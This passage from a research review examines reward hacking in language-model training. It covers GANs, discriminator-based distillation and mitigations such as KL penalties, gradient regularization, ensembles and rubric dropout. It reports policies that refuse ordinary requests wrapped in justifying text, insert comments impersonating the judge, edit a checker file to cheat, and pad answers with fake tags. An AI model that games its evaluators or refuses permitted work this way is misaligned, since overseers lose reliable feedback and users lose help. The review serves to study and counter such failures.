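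Liu and colleagues also varied how much the 8-billion-parameter judge reasoned, training versions that wrote an average of about 43, 200 or 980 tokens before each rating. Policies overoptimized most severely against the 43-token version, and on average they earned the most gold reward when trained against the 980-token version.

The policies' responses were bad, so these results don't show that reasoning solves the problem. A policy based on Llama 3.1 8B had learned to refuse ordinary requests and surround the refusal with text that made it look justified. It did this consistently in the more than 100 responses that Liu and colleagues inspected. The gold reward had kept rising because gpt-oss-120b was making the same mistake as the smaller judge. They rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn against this pattern, but it still rated the responses highly.

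The same policy did well on Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares responses. GPT-4.1 chose the policy's creative writing over a Gemini model's about 90% of the time, which placed the policy above several much more capable models. A second Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, nearly matched OpenAI's o3 on creative writing and difficult general requests. It too relied on misleading text aimed at the judge. A policy with 8 billion parameters had learned to fool judges far more capable than itself.

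This closely parallels the Go attacks. Adversaries trained against a KataGo that searched more had learned to hide their traps better, and the policies trained against reasoning judges learned an exploit that also worked on stronger judges. The policies' gold reward also rose slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps, then much faster, as if they had discovered the exploit after a long search.

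The Go adversaries did poorly against programs they had not trained against, but the Llama policy's exploit also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the policy's training. It worked on gpt-oss-120b too, but this is less surprising because the training judge had learned to imitate that model's reasoning and may have learned its weaknesses as well. In Wang's experiments, by contrast, wrong answers that fooled Qwen judges fooled a Llama judge only partly or hardly at all. How well an exploit transfers probably depends on whether it relies on one judge's particular mistakes or on a weakness that many judges share.

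Liu and colleagues trained three policies in this way, and only the Llama policy did so well on Arena-Hard. They think the starting models explain the difference. The other two policies were not obviously less capable, so the starting policy's tendencies may matter more than its general ability.

### Finding an exploit, finding it sooner and hiding it

A policy's capability could affect whether it finds an exploit, how soon it finds one, and how hard the exploit is for people to notice. The evidence differs for each.

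A policy can find an exploit without being better than the judge at the task. It needs to produce a response during training that the judge overrates. The policy in Wang's experiments that could solve only a third of the problems produced such responses just by making ordinary mistakes. Capability would matter more for an exploit that requires planning or precise control, or that a policy would try only if it understood how the judge works.

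The timing of exploitation seems to depend more on the judge than on the policy, at least at the policy sizes tested so far. A more capable policy may learn an exploit faster once it has found one, but it also earns more reward from good answers, so it has less to gain from bad ones. These effects could cancel out, which would explain why Gao and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues saw so little difference between policy sizes. They might not cancel out if the policy were much more capable.

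These experiments show no simple relationship between a policy's capability and how easily people can notice its exploits. Some of the most blatant exploits came from the most capable policy. Without an opposing model to criticize its answers, Kenton and colleagues' policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its responses did this, and by 60%, almost all did. Anyone reading them would have noticed something wrong. The refusals that fooled gpt-oss-120b would have been just as obvious to the person who asked for help.

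The much smaller policies in Wang's experiments made errors that are harder to see. Wang recorded the first error in each of 220 of the wrong answers that judges had accepted. In 127 of them it was a flawed plan for solving the problem, and in 54 it was an arithmetic slip. The answers were fluent and confident, so a reader would have to work through the problem to catch the mistake.

One likely reason is that the reward in these experiments came only from a judge, so the policies had no incentive to hide anything from people. Policies can have that incentive when people supply the ratings. Wen and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) that training on human feedback can encourage answers that are convincing but wrong. A more capable policy can also attempt problems that few people can check, where even an honest mistake may go unnoticed. None of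 the experiments that varied the policy's size measured how often people could spot its exploits.

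## What do GANs and adversarial imitation learning show about gaming a learned discriminator?

Since 2014, researchers have built image generators by training one network, the generator, to fool another, the discriminator. The discriminator is a learned evaluator that estimates how likely a sample is to be real data rather than the generator's output, and the generator is trained only to raise that estimate. Most of the judges and reward models described so far stayed frozen while the policy trained, but a discriminator usually keeps learning, so these systems show what changes when the evaluator can adapt to an exploit.

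### The two-player game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method, which researchers now call a generative adversarial network, or GAN. The generator G turns random noise z into a sample, such as an image. The discriminator's output D(x) is its estimate of the probability that x is real. The two networks play a game with the value

average of log D(x) over real data + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated samples

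The discriminator is trained to raise this value and the generator to lower it. If the discriminator assigns 0.9 to every real sample and 0.1 to every fake, the value is 2 log 0.9, or about −0.21. If it can't tell them apart and assigns 0.5 to every sample, the value is 2 log 0.5, or about −1.39.

Suppose the generator stays fixed. At any point x, the discriminator's choice of D(x) contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_gen(x) log(1 − D(x)), where p_data and p_gen are the probability densities of real and generated samples. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best possible discriminator:

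D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

If real samples are three times as common as generated ones at some point, an optimal discriminator outputs 0.75 there. This score depends on the ratio of the two densities, so it can be very high even where real data are rare, as long as generated samples are much rarer still.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator does best when its distribution matches the data, at which point the discriminator gives every sample a 0.5 probability of being real. They also proved that training reaches this point if the discriminator finds its best response before each small change to the generator's distribution. This guarantee doesn't apply in practice, because the proof assumes that training adjusts the distribution directly, when it actually adjusts a neural network's weights.

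A GAN's generator also has better access to its evaluator than a policy trained with GRPO does, because it learns from gradients computed through the discriminator.

### What happens when the discriminator is frozen

A one-dimensional example shows why the discriminator has to keep learning. Suppose the real data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generator's samples have the same spread but a mean of 2. The best discriminator is D(x) = σ(2 − 2x), where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula. It gives 0.12 at 2, where the generator's samples are centered, and 0.88 at 0, where the data are. But its score keeps rising as x falls below 0. At −3, real samples are rare but about 3,000 times as common as generated ones, so the score is 0.9997.

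The generator now shifts its mean at each step by 0.1 times the slope of log(D / (1 − D)). Against the frozen discriminator, this slope is always −2, so the mean falls by 0.2 per step indefinitely. If the discriminator is instead updated to its best response before every step, the slope is minus the current mean, so the mean shrinks by 10% per step.

| Step | Mean, frozen discriminator | Frozen discriminator's score at that mean | Mean, retrained discriminator |
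|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.12 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 20 | −2.0 | 0.998 | 0.24 |
| 50 | −8.0 | Above 0.9999999 | 0.01 |

The frozen discriminator gives useful guidance at first, and after ten steps the generator matches the data perfectly. After that, the discriminator's score keeps rising while the generator moves away from the data, much as the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The discriminator made no errors on the samples it learned from, because it was the best possible one for the original generator, but its scores became misleading because the generator changed.

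Real discriminators extrapolate in a similar way. According to *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), Goodfellow's guide to GANs, deep networks tend to extrapolate linearly and give extremely confident predictions on inputs designed to fool them. One remedy is to discourage extreme scores by training the discriminator to output 0.9 instead of 1 for real samples.

### Mode collapse and cycling

Training both networks together can also make the generator cycle between outputs. Suppose half of the real images show cats and half show dogs, but 90% of the generator's images show cats. The best discriminator gives cat images a 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 0.36 probability of being real and dog images 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83. If the generator then trains for too long before the discriminator's next update, it will draw only dogs. The updated discriminator gives dogs 0.33 and cats 1.0, so the generator switches to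 drawing only cats, and the cycle can continue indefinitely.

In mode collapse, a generator covers only a small part of the data. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* describes an experiment on data with several separate clusters, in which the generator produced one cluster at a time and moved to another whenever the discriminator learned to reject it. Complete collapse is rare, but partial collapse is common. For example, a generator may produce many images with the same colors or several views of the same dog.

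The cause is the order in which the generator and discriminator are optimized. A generator must reproduce the whole distribution to do well against every possible discriminator, but if it only has to do well against the current one, it should always produce the single output with the highest score. Ordinary training falls somewhere between the two. One remedy lets the discriminator compare each sample with others in the same batch, so it can detect when generated samples are too alike. Another accounts for how the discriminator would change over its next few updates when updating the generator.

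Mode collapse is a form of exploitation that can be detected only by comparing many outputs. Each picture of a dog may be excellent, but the pictures vary too little. A judge that grades one response at a time would miss this too.

### Imitation learning with a learned reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, applied the idea to agents that act over many steps. Their discriminator sees a situation and the action taken in it, and estimates whether the pair came from an expert or from the policy. The policy never sees a true reward. If D is the estimated probability that the pair came from the expert, the policy's reward for that step is

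−log(1 − D)

Training alternates between updating the discriminator on the policy's latest behavior and improving the policy by reinforcement learning. A limit on the KL divergence of each policy update keeps the policy from changing much before the discriminator is updated again.

Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks. They created the experts using each task's true reward function, which also served as the gold reward for scoring the results. On most of the harder physics tasks, the policy nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. When controlling a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while a policy trained only to copy the expert's actions never got above 60%. The discriminator was no larger than the policy, and the policy, like the Go adversaries, started from random weights. A small learned evaluator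 can therefore support a lot of useful optimization if it keeps learning.

The form of the reward can still distort what the policy learns. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so every extra step adds to the total. A policy that finishes a task in 50 steps with D at 0.5 earns about 35, while one that imitates the expert badly, with D at 0.3, but takes 100 steps earns about 36. Rewarding extra steps is useful when the task is to stay upright, but not when it is to finish quickly. Using log D instead encourages the policy to end early, because the reward is then negative at every step. Finishing properly in 50 steps with D at 0.5 gives a total of about −35, while failing after one step with D at 0.1 gives −2.3.

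Kostrikov and colleagues studied this bias in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2019). To correct it, they treat the end of an episode as a separate state, and the discriminator learns a reward for it as it does for any other state. Ending early then benefits the policy only if the expert would have ended there too.

Discriminators can also learn to recognize the expert by visual details irrelevant to the task, as Zolna and colleagues showed with camera images of robots in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019). The agent then gets little useful guidance, because doing the task better doesn't change those details. Their remedy limits how well the discriminator can tell expert images from agent images when the images contain no information about the task.

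The same thing happens with text. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a story-writing model against a discriminator that compared its stories with human ones. When the discriminator was given the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down during training. When it was given only short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone, training was steadier and the stories did better with a separate judge. Training a discriminator doesn't favor meaningful differences over trivial ones if both reveal who wrote the text.

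### Language models against frozen and learning discriminators

The most direct comparison for language models is in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025). Distillation trains a small "student" model to behave like a larger "teacher". Here the teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the researchers could collect its text but could not see its internal probabilities. In the paper's method, GAD, the discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra layer that outputs a score. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, using the Bradley–Terry formula with the teacher's response always marked as better. GRPO trains the student to earn a high score from the discriminator.

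To test whether the discriminator needed to keep learning, the researchers first trained a student to copy the teacher's responses. With the student frozen, they trained a discriminator on its outputs. They then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward to train the student further. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the discriminator with responses of up to 1,300 tokens, compared with an average of 329 for the teacher's responses to the main test prompts. When the student and discriminator trained together, the researchers saw no such failure over thousands of steps.

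The one-dimensional example predicts this result. The frozen discriminator had compared the teacher with only one particular student, so it had no training data on the very long responses that a changed student might write. A typical reward model learns from more varied comparisons, so it may take longer to exploit. The student also had many chances to find the error. It wrote eight responses to each of 256 prompts per step, or roughly 600,000 responses by step 300, about eight times as many as in a full run by Lyu and colleagues.

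Joint training may not have entirely removed the preference for length. The largest student, with 14 billion parameters, averaged 322 tokens per response before distillation and 439 after GAD, which was a third more than the teacher's average. The researchers also chose which version of each student to report partly based on whether its responses were an acceptable length. Still, in most comparisons, human raters preferred GAD's students to the originals and to students that had only copied the teacher, so the improvement was not limited to the discriminator's scores.

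Work on music supports the comparison. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy to play chords along with a live melody. Its reward came from fixed models that scored how well the chords fitted the melody, and the policy learned to repeat a few safe chords. One musician who tried an earlier system with this problem complained that it "just keeps giving me the same two chords". A KL penalty was not enough to prevent the repetition. Adding a reward from a discriminator that learned alongside the policy restored much of the variety without making the harmony worse, because repetitive chords scored well with the fixed models but were easy to distinguish from real music.

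*CoRe* (2026) reports a similar contrast for video generators. Under a fixed reward, the scores of generated videos drifted away from those of real ones, while under a reward model that kept learning, the gap stayed near zero. A weak discriminator might still score generated videos the same as real ones despite an obvious fault, so *CoRe* also trains the generator to match the internal features of good real videos.

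### Keeping the discriminator in step

Researchers disagree about how often to update the discriminator. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* argues that a discriminator cannot be too good, because the theory assumes the best possible one, but it also reports that extra discriminator updates rarely helped in practice. Wu and colleagues worried that a discriminator that learned too fast would reject everything and leave the policy with nothing to learn from. After a short initial phase, they updated theirs only when the policy's recent reward from it averaged above 1.0 (a score of about 0.63). *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead updates the discriminator several times for each update of the language model, because an undertrained discriminator gives noisy rewards that are easier to exploit.

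In Ye and colleagues' experiments, balance between the student and the discriminator mattered more than the discriminator's size. Making the discriminator at least twice as large slightly lowered the students' ratings. Students also did worse if either network skipped its initial training on the teacher's responses. A student that skipped this training wrote responses so unlike the teacher's that the discriminator could tell them apart too easily.

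GRPO adds another problem because it rescales the scores within each group. Four responses that score 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 get the same advantages as four that score 0, 1, 2 and 3, but a tiny discriminator error could reverse the ranking in the first group. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) found that a noticeable share of prompts in GAD training produced scores this close together. The problem should grow as the student improves, since only noise would separate the scores of a student that imitated perfectly.

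### Why discriminators forget

A discriminator that always learns from the policy's latest outputs can lose its defense against earlier ones. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the best score under GAD's training objective is

log(teacher's probability of the response / probability of the response among the negatives) + a constant for each prompt

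The discriminator learns to score the student's responses (the negatives) lower than the teacher's. Ignoring a constant, an ideal discriminator's score is the log of how often the teacher gives a response divided by how often the student does. Suppose the teacher gives an empty, polite answer 1% of the time. If the student starts giving it 50% of the time, its score falls to log(0.01 / 0.5) = −3.9, and the student learns to avoid it. A discriminator that keeps learning corrects an exploit in this way. But once the student gives that answer only 0.1% of the time, the score rises to log(0.01 / 0.001) = +2.3, and training encourages the answer again. Even an ideal discriminator stops penalizing the answer, because its score depends on how often the student gives it now.

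As a remedy, Ma and colleagues keep old negatives. Half of each discriminator batch comes from a pool of recent comparisons, while the student still learns only from its new responses. If the student gave the polite answer in 50% of the pooled responses, that answer would make up about 25% of all negatives, and its score would stay low at −3.2.

Compared with GAD, this method raised the ratings of two students, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points. These gains are averages over four sets of prompts and varied with the student and the judge. The pool scored higher in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, though these results are not independent. In one run of 748 updates, the discriminator's accuracy on the latest responses fell below 50% six times under GAD and once with the pool. Accuracy below 50% means that the discriminator ranks the student's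 responses above the teacher's more often than not.

These gains are modest, and the experiment did not track whether particular exploits came back. The pool covers only about 16 training steps, so it can dampen rapid swings but would not preserve what was learned hundreds of steps earlier. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also reuses good and bad examples from earlier rounds, and it caps the reward for each token so that one extreme score cannot dominate an update.

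When a Go program is trained repeatedly against new adversaries, the rules of Go determine who won each game, but a discriminator has no such rules to rely on. It can keep up with the generator or policy it is trained against only because the source of each training example is already known, so labeling takes no extra work.

### Free labels and where they come from

A discriminator can learn from every new output without anyone judging it, because the label depends only on where the sample came from. In *GLARE* (2026), which trains a model to forecast social behavior, the continuation that really occurred is the positive example and the policy's own continuations are the negatives. If the policy finds an exploit, each output that uses it becomes another correctly labeled negative example for training the discriminator.

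Training a reward model requires labels for which response is better, and knowing where a response came from isn't enough to assign them. People or a stronger model must judge the policy's new outputs, which takes time and introduces new errors. Even if a discriminator can keep up, developers may not be able to collect these judgments fast enough.

*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) trains a generator to write false claims and a detector to catch them. The generator learned to earn reward with responses that were not hallucinations, which put wrong labels into the detector's training data. When the researchers added a check that each claim contradicted its source text, the generator switched to trivial responses and refusals, so they had to penalize those too. A GAN doesn't have this problem because its labels depend on whether an image was generated, not on what it shows.

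Letting the evaluator learn is therefore not enough by itself to prevent exploitation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can settle on a shared exploit unless outside preferences or real competition prevent it. In a GAN, the real data are an outside standard that the generator cannot change.

### A discriminator rewards resemblance

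The discriminator's automatic labels describe where an answer came from, not how good it is. Suppose a teacher solves 20% of a set of problems and its student solves 60%. If the discriminator can recognize correct answers, its optimal score is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25 for correct answers and 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67 for wrong ones. It would reward the student for getting worse, because wrong answers are more typical of the teacher.

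A discriminator that can't recognize correct answers won't teach a model to produce them. Damani and colleagues trained a model to fix bugs using only a discriminator's score as the reward. The model learned to make small edits like those of human programmers, but it fixed no more bugs than before training.

Their main method multiplies the discriminator's score by a second reward, which is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. The tests check correctness, and the discriminator favors solutions that look like a person wrote them. The share of bugs fixed rose from 50% to 65% while the edits stayed small. A model trained on the tests alone also fixed many more bugs, but it often rewrote the whole program.

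They also used the method on Countdown-Code, the number puzzle in which a model can cheat by editing the file that checks its answer. Models trained with the flawed check alone ended up cheating more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty. With the discriminator, cheating rose briefly around step 30, then fell to about 1%, and the share of problems truly solved rose from 20% to 60%. Once cheating became common, the discriminator could easily use it to recognize the model's outputs.

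This worked because most of the example solutions were honest. About 10% of them cheated, and a discriminator trained only to tell the examples from the model's solutions doesn't penalize cheating at that rate. By the formula for the best discriminator, a cheating solution would score 0.1 when 90% of the model's solutions cheat. When 10% do, it would score 0.5, the same as an honest solution. The model's cheating rate still fell below 10%, but the experiment doesn't establish why. If most of the examples had cheated, the same method would have encouraged cheating.

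An apparent improvement over the training data can be hard to interpret. GPT-4o rated the responses of Ye and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter student at 52.1 on the main test set, slightly above the teacher's 51.7. But the discriminator had learned only to rank the teacher's responses higher, so its scores are no evidence that the student had surpassed its teacher, and GPT-4o may have rated the student higher because its responses were longer. A reward model trained on judgments of quality could, at least in principle, prefer an answer better than any in its data, whereas a discriminator would mark that answer down for being unusual.

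## Can training keep a policy away from its evaluator's errors?

Correcting a reward model or a judge requires new judgments of quality, so developers often leave the evaluator unchanged and limit how the policy learns from its scores. They can keep the policy close to its starting point, steer it away from abrupt gains in reward, combine several evaluators or vary the grading criteria. Each method relies on an assumption about how exploits differ from good answers, and none locates the evaluator's errors.

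### Staying close to the starting model

A KL penalty relies on exploits being rare in the starting model's output. By the formula behind DPO, the best policy under a penalty of strength β weights each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the evaluator's score. The table shows how common an exploit becomes under this policy if the evaluator scores it 0.5 higher than every other response.

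| Exploit's starting share | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 69% |
| 1 in 10 | 58% | 94% | 99.96% |

A strong penalty suppresses an unusual exploit but does much less against a mistake the model already makes often. Halving the penalty can turn a negligible exploit into the usual response. If the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, even a strong penalty may not help.

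The KL penalty also discourages unusual good answers as strongly as unusual exploits, which is a drawback when a task needs behavior far from the starting model's. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Some runs took their main reward from a rule that checked the final answer, and others from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that was given the correct answer and scored responses from 1 to 5. The table shows test accuracy after training, including with gradient regularization, their alternative to the KL penalty.

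| Policy (accuracy before training) | Reward | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B (3.0%) | Rule | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 0.5B (3.0%) | Judge | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5B (37.5%) | Rule | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 1.5B (37.5%) | Judge | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When the rule supplied the reward, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's score by 8 points and the larger one's by almost nothing, probably because the smaller policy had much more to learn. When the judge supplied the reward, the penalty kept the larger policy from collapsing. The researchers did not tune the penalty's strength for these tasks, so a better setting might have caused a smaller drop or given more protection.

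Developers have handled this tradeoff differently. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the penalty, while the Kimi K2 team kept it.

It is also unclear whether the KL penalty does more than slow training. Gao and colleagues varied its strength and found that, at a given KL divergence from the starting policy, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, so its effect was much like stopping training early. They warned that other training settings might give a different result.

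They also pointed out that a small, targeted change can greatly alter a policy's behavior while adding little KL divergence. Yue and Vance used a KL penalty throughout when they trained policies to answer or abstain, and one policy still learned to refuse nearly all questions about the capitals of former states.

A variation called a reference reset suggests that a penalty can do more than delay exploitation. Developers periodically replace the starting model in the penalty with the current policy, so the policy can keep moving away from the original model, but only in stages. In theory, the best policy after k stages with a penalty of strength β is the same as under a single penalty of strength β/k. But when Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, resets led to a much higher gold reward than a weaker penalty did at a similar proxy reward. A model with 1 billion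 parameters beat the reference summaries 78% of the time with resets and 62% with an ordinary penalty. Two of the other three models also improved, but a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters did not, and resets took many more training steps.

### Knowing when to stop

Early stopping doesn't change the reward, but it requires a way to tell when the gold reward has peaked. *Rubric Dropout* trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, supplied the gold reward on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical prompts. The gold reward peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same prompts kept rising to 72%.

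The judge used to find that peak costs at least 20 times as much per token. Running it every 20 steps costs far less than having it grade every response in training, but still requires a better evaluator than the one used for the reward. Comparing the policy with and without the rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues do, could provide a signal without a second judge.

Stopping training after a fixed number of steps would be a poor substitute, because in the experiments with planted biases, exploitation began at points that varied by hundreds of steps, depending on the bias and the task. A policy that learns several skills in one run might also still be improving at some of them when it begins to exploit the evaluator on others.

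### Avoiding steep gains in reward

Gradient regularization relies on a different assumption, that small changes to a response rarely change its quality much. Suppose two responses differ only in a few extra brackets. People should choose each about half the time. If a reward model scores one 3 points higher, it predicts that people will choose that one 95% of the time, so it must be badly wrong about at least one of them. A high score that depends on such details is a sharp maximum, meaning that small changes to the response lower the score a lot.

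Ackermann and colleagues turn this into a bound on the reward model's error. Let L limit how quickly true quality can change with distance between responses. Let P be the probability that two sampled responses lie within a distance δ of each other but have proxy rewards more than K apart, where K is larger than Lδ. The reward model's average loss on the policy's responses then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

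2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P

A policy that samples fewer of these pairs removes this source of error. To encourage that, gradient regularization maximizes

expected proxy reward − γ · ‖gradient of the expected proxy reward‖²

The gradient measures how the expected reward changes as the policy's weights change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, but it is large on the sides of a narrow one, so the penalty favors broad peaks. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it and computes the gradient again on the same responses. It uses the difference between the two gradients to work out how to make the slope gentler. In one set of experiments, this increased the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which was small compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

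The clearest test used the smaller GSM8K policy trained with the judge. Without any restraint, the judge's score rose sharply while accuracy peaked early and then fell. The policy was filling its answers with brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient grew as this exploitation began, which suggests that developers could monitor its size for warning signs.

Accuracy averaged 41% over three runs with gradient regularization, compared with 24% with a KL penalty and 21% without restraint. The differences between runs were much smaller than the improvement. But the same method reached 56% when the reward came from the rule rather than the judge, so the judge's errors still appear to have lowered accuracy a lot.

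The method also improved accuracy when the reward was the rule, which left much less to exploit, so some of its benefit may come from steadier training.

The mathematical argument doesn't strictly apply to text, because it assumes that responses vary continuously. In arithmetic, for example, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that an evaluator might have broad, flat regions of error. Gradient regularization could then lead the policy toward an exploit, and a small gradient would be falsely reassuring. They did not see this happen and knew of no reward with such regions.

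However, some of the errors described earlier look fairly flat. *Reward Under Attack* found token sequences that kept their high scores after small changes, and Wang's judges accepted many different fluent but wrong solutions. A policy can drift into errors like these without any abrupt gain in reward.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several evaluators, on the assumption that an exploit will work on only some of them. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average.

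Suppose five reward models score an exploit at 0.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and all score a good answer at 0.38. The exploit has the higher average, at 0.40. Using each answer's lowest score instead would favor the good answer, because the exploit's lowest is 0.2. Subtracting half the variance from the average would also favor the good answer, because it reduces the exploit's score to 0.366 and leaves the good answer's at 0.38.

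Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. The five reward models in each ensemble differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. When the policy chose the best of up to 12,500 responses, the gold reward never fell with the two cautious rules, but it did fall with the plain average when labels were flipped.

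In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only with a KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, preventing it took a penalty of 0.2, which greatly reduced the policy's final gold reward.

Later that year, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favorable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each into five reward models. Reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than those from the same run, and they made better ensembles. In one test with best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen by an ensemble from different runs beat the original policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87% for an ensemble from a single run and 85% for a single reward model.

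But every member of these ensembles rewarded some of the same faults:

- Answers from an assistant came as lists about half the time after training, compared with 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

The likely reason is that the reward models had learned from the same comparisons and extrapolated from them in the same way. Their agreement on unfamiliar responses was not evidence that they were right.

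### How many independent judges an ensemble contains

The benefit of an ensemble depends on how strongly its members' errors correlate. If J evaluators have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent evaluators. As J grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so adding more evaluators eventually stops helping.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much nine language models from seven families share errors. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent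 judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Kohli did not train a policy against the panel, but a policy trained that way could exploit any error that the whole panel shares.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found that four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This may be an underestimate, because they measured errors against another learned evaluator, and any error in that evaluator looks like an error shared by all four reward models.

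Their analysis also shows how little such an ensemble adds under heavy optimization. For errors with a normal distribution, the most by which the selected response is overrated, on average, is

√(2v log n)

where v is the variance of the ensemble's error and n is the number of responses searched. An ensemble worth 1.5 evaluators divides v by 1.5. It therefore has the same limit with 1,000 responses as a single evaluator has with 100, since log 1,000 is 1.5 times log 100. The ensemble allows more search before errors reach a given size, but they keep growing.

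Penalizing disagreement can't remove shared errors either. Afrin and Shihab prove that if every evaluator overrates a response by the same amount, the scores alone can't distinguish it from a better response, so finding the error requires outside evidence of quality. In their test with five reward models, ensembles chose correct answers slightly more often than single models, but no method of combining scores clearly beat the plain average. The test was weak because the model writing the answers got only 3% right.

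Training experiments show the same limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used several language models as judges on GSM8K. The reward rose more smoothly than with one judge, but accuracy still fell late in training as the reward kept rising. Yue and Vance tried a majority vote of five strict judges, which rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers about former capitals. The two policies trained on such votes refused questions on 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. Here the judges' shared error was rejecting good answers rather than accepting bad ones, and voting did not correct it either.

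### Removing criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* varies the reward while using a single judge. At each training step, it removes a random fraction of the rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. It scores all responses to the same prompt on the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

Before GRPO rescales the rewards, removing half the criteria halves every response's average lead over its group. The ranking stays the same on average, but the reliability of each lead changes. Suppose one response leads by 4 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, the first response loses its whole lead half the time, while the second does so only 1 time in 16. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a noisier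 reward than broad improvement does. The researchers offer this explanation only as an intuition.

The table shows gold scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6 for Qwen3 policies of three sizes trained on medical and science rubrics. Each score is the average over steps 400 to 600, on prompts outside the training data.

| Policy and field | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
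| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout rates of 30% to 50% worked best overall. At 60%, the larger medical policy did slightly worse than with no dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

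Most of these results come from single runs, and the one repeated setting gave inconsistent results. The 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout scored 26.2 in its first run but 23.1 in its second, about the same as without dropout. The gains in science are larger and more convincing.

Rubrics often state the same requirement more than once, which weakens the method. If two criteria are nearly identical and each has a 50% chance of being removed, both are removed only a quarter of the time. Grouping similar criteria and removing them together raised the gold score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points across the six combinations of policy and field.

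### Do exploits lie beside good answers or beyond them?

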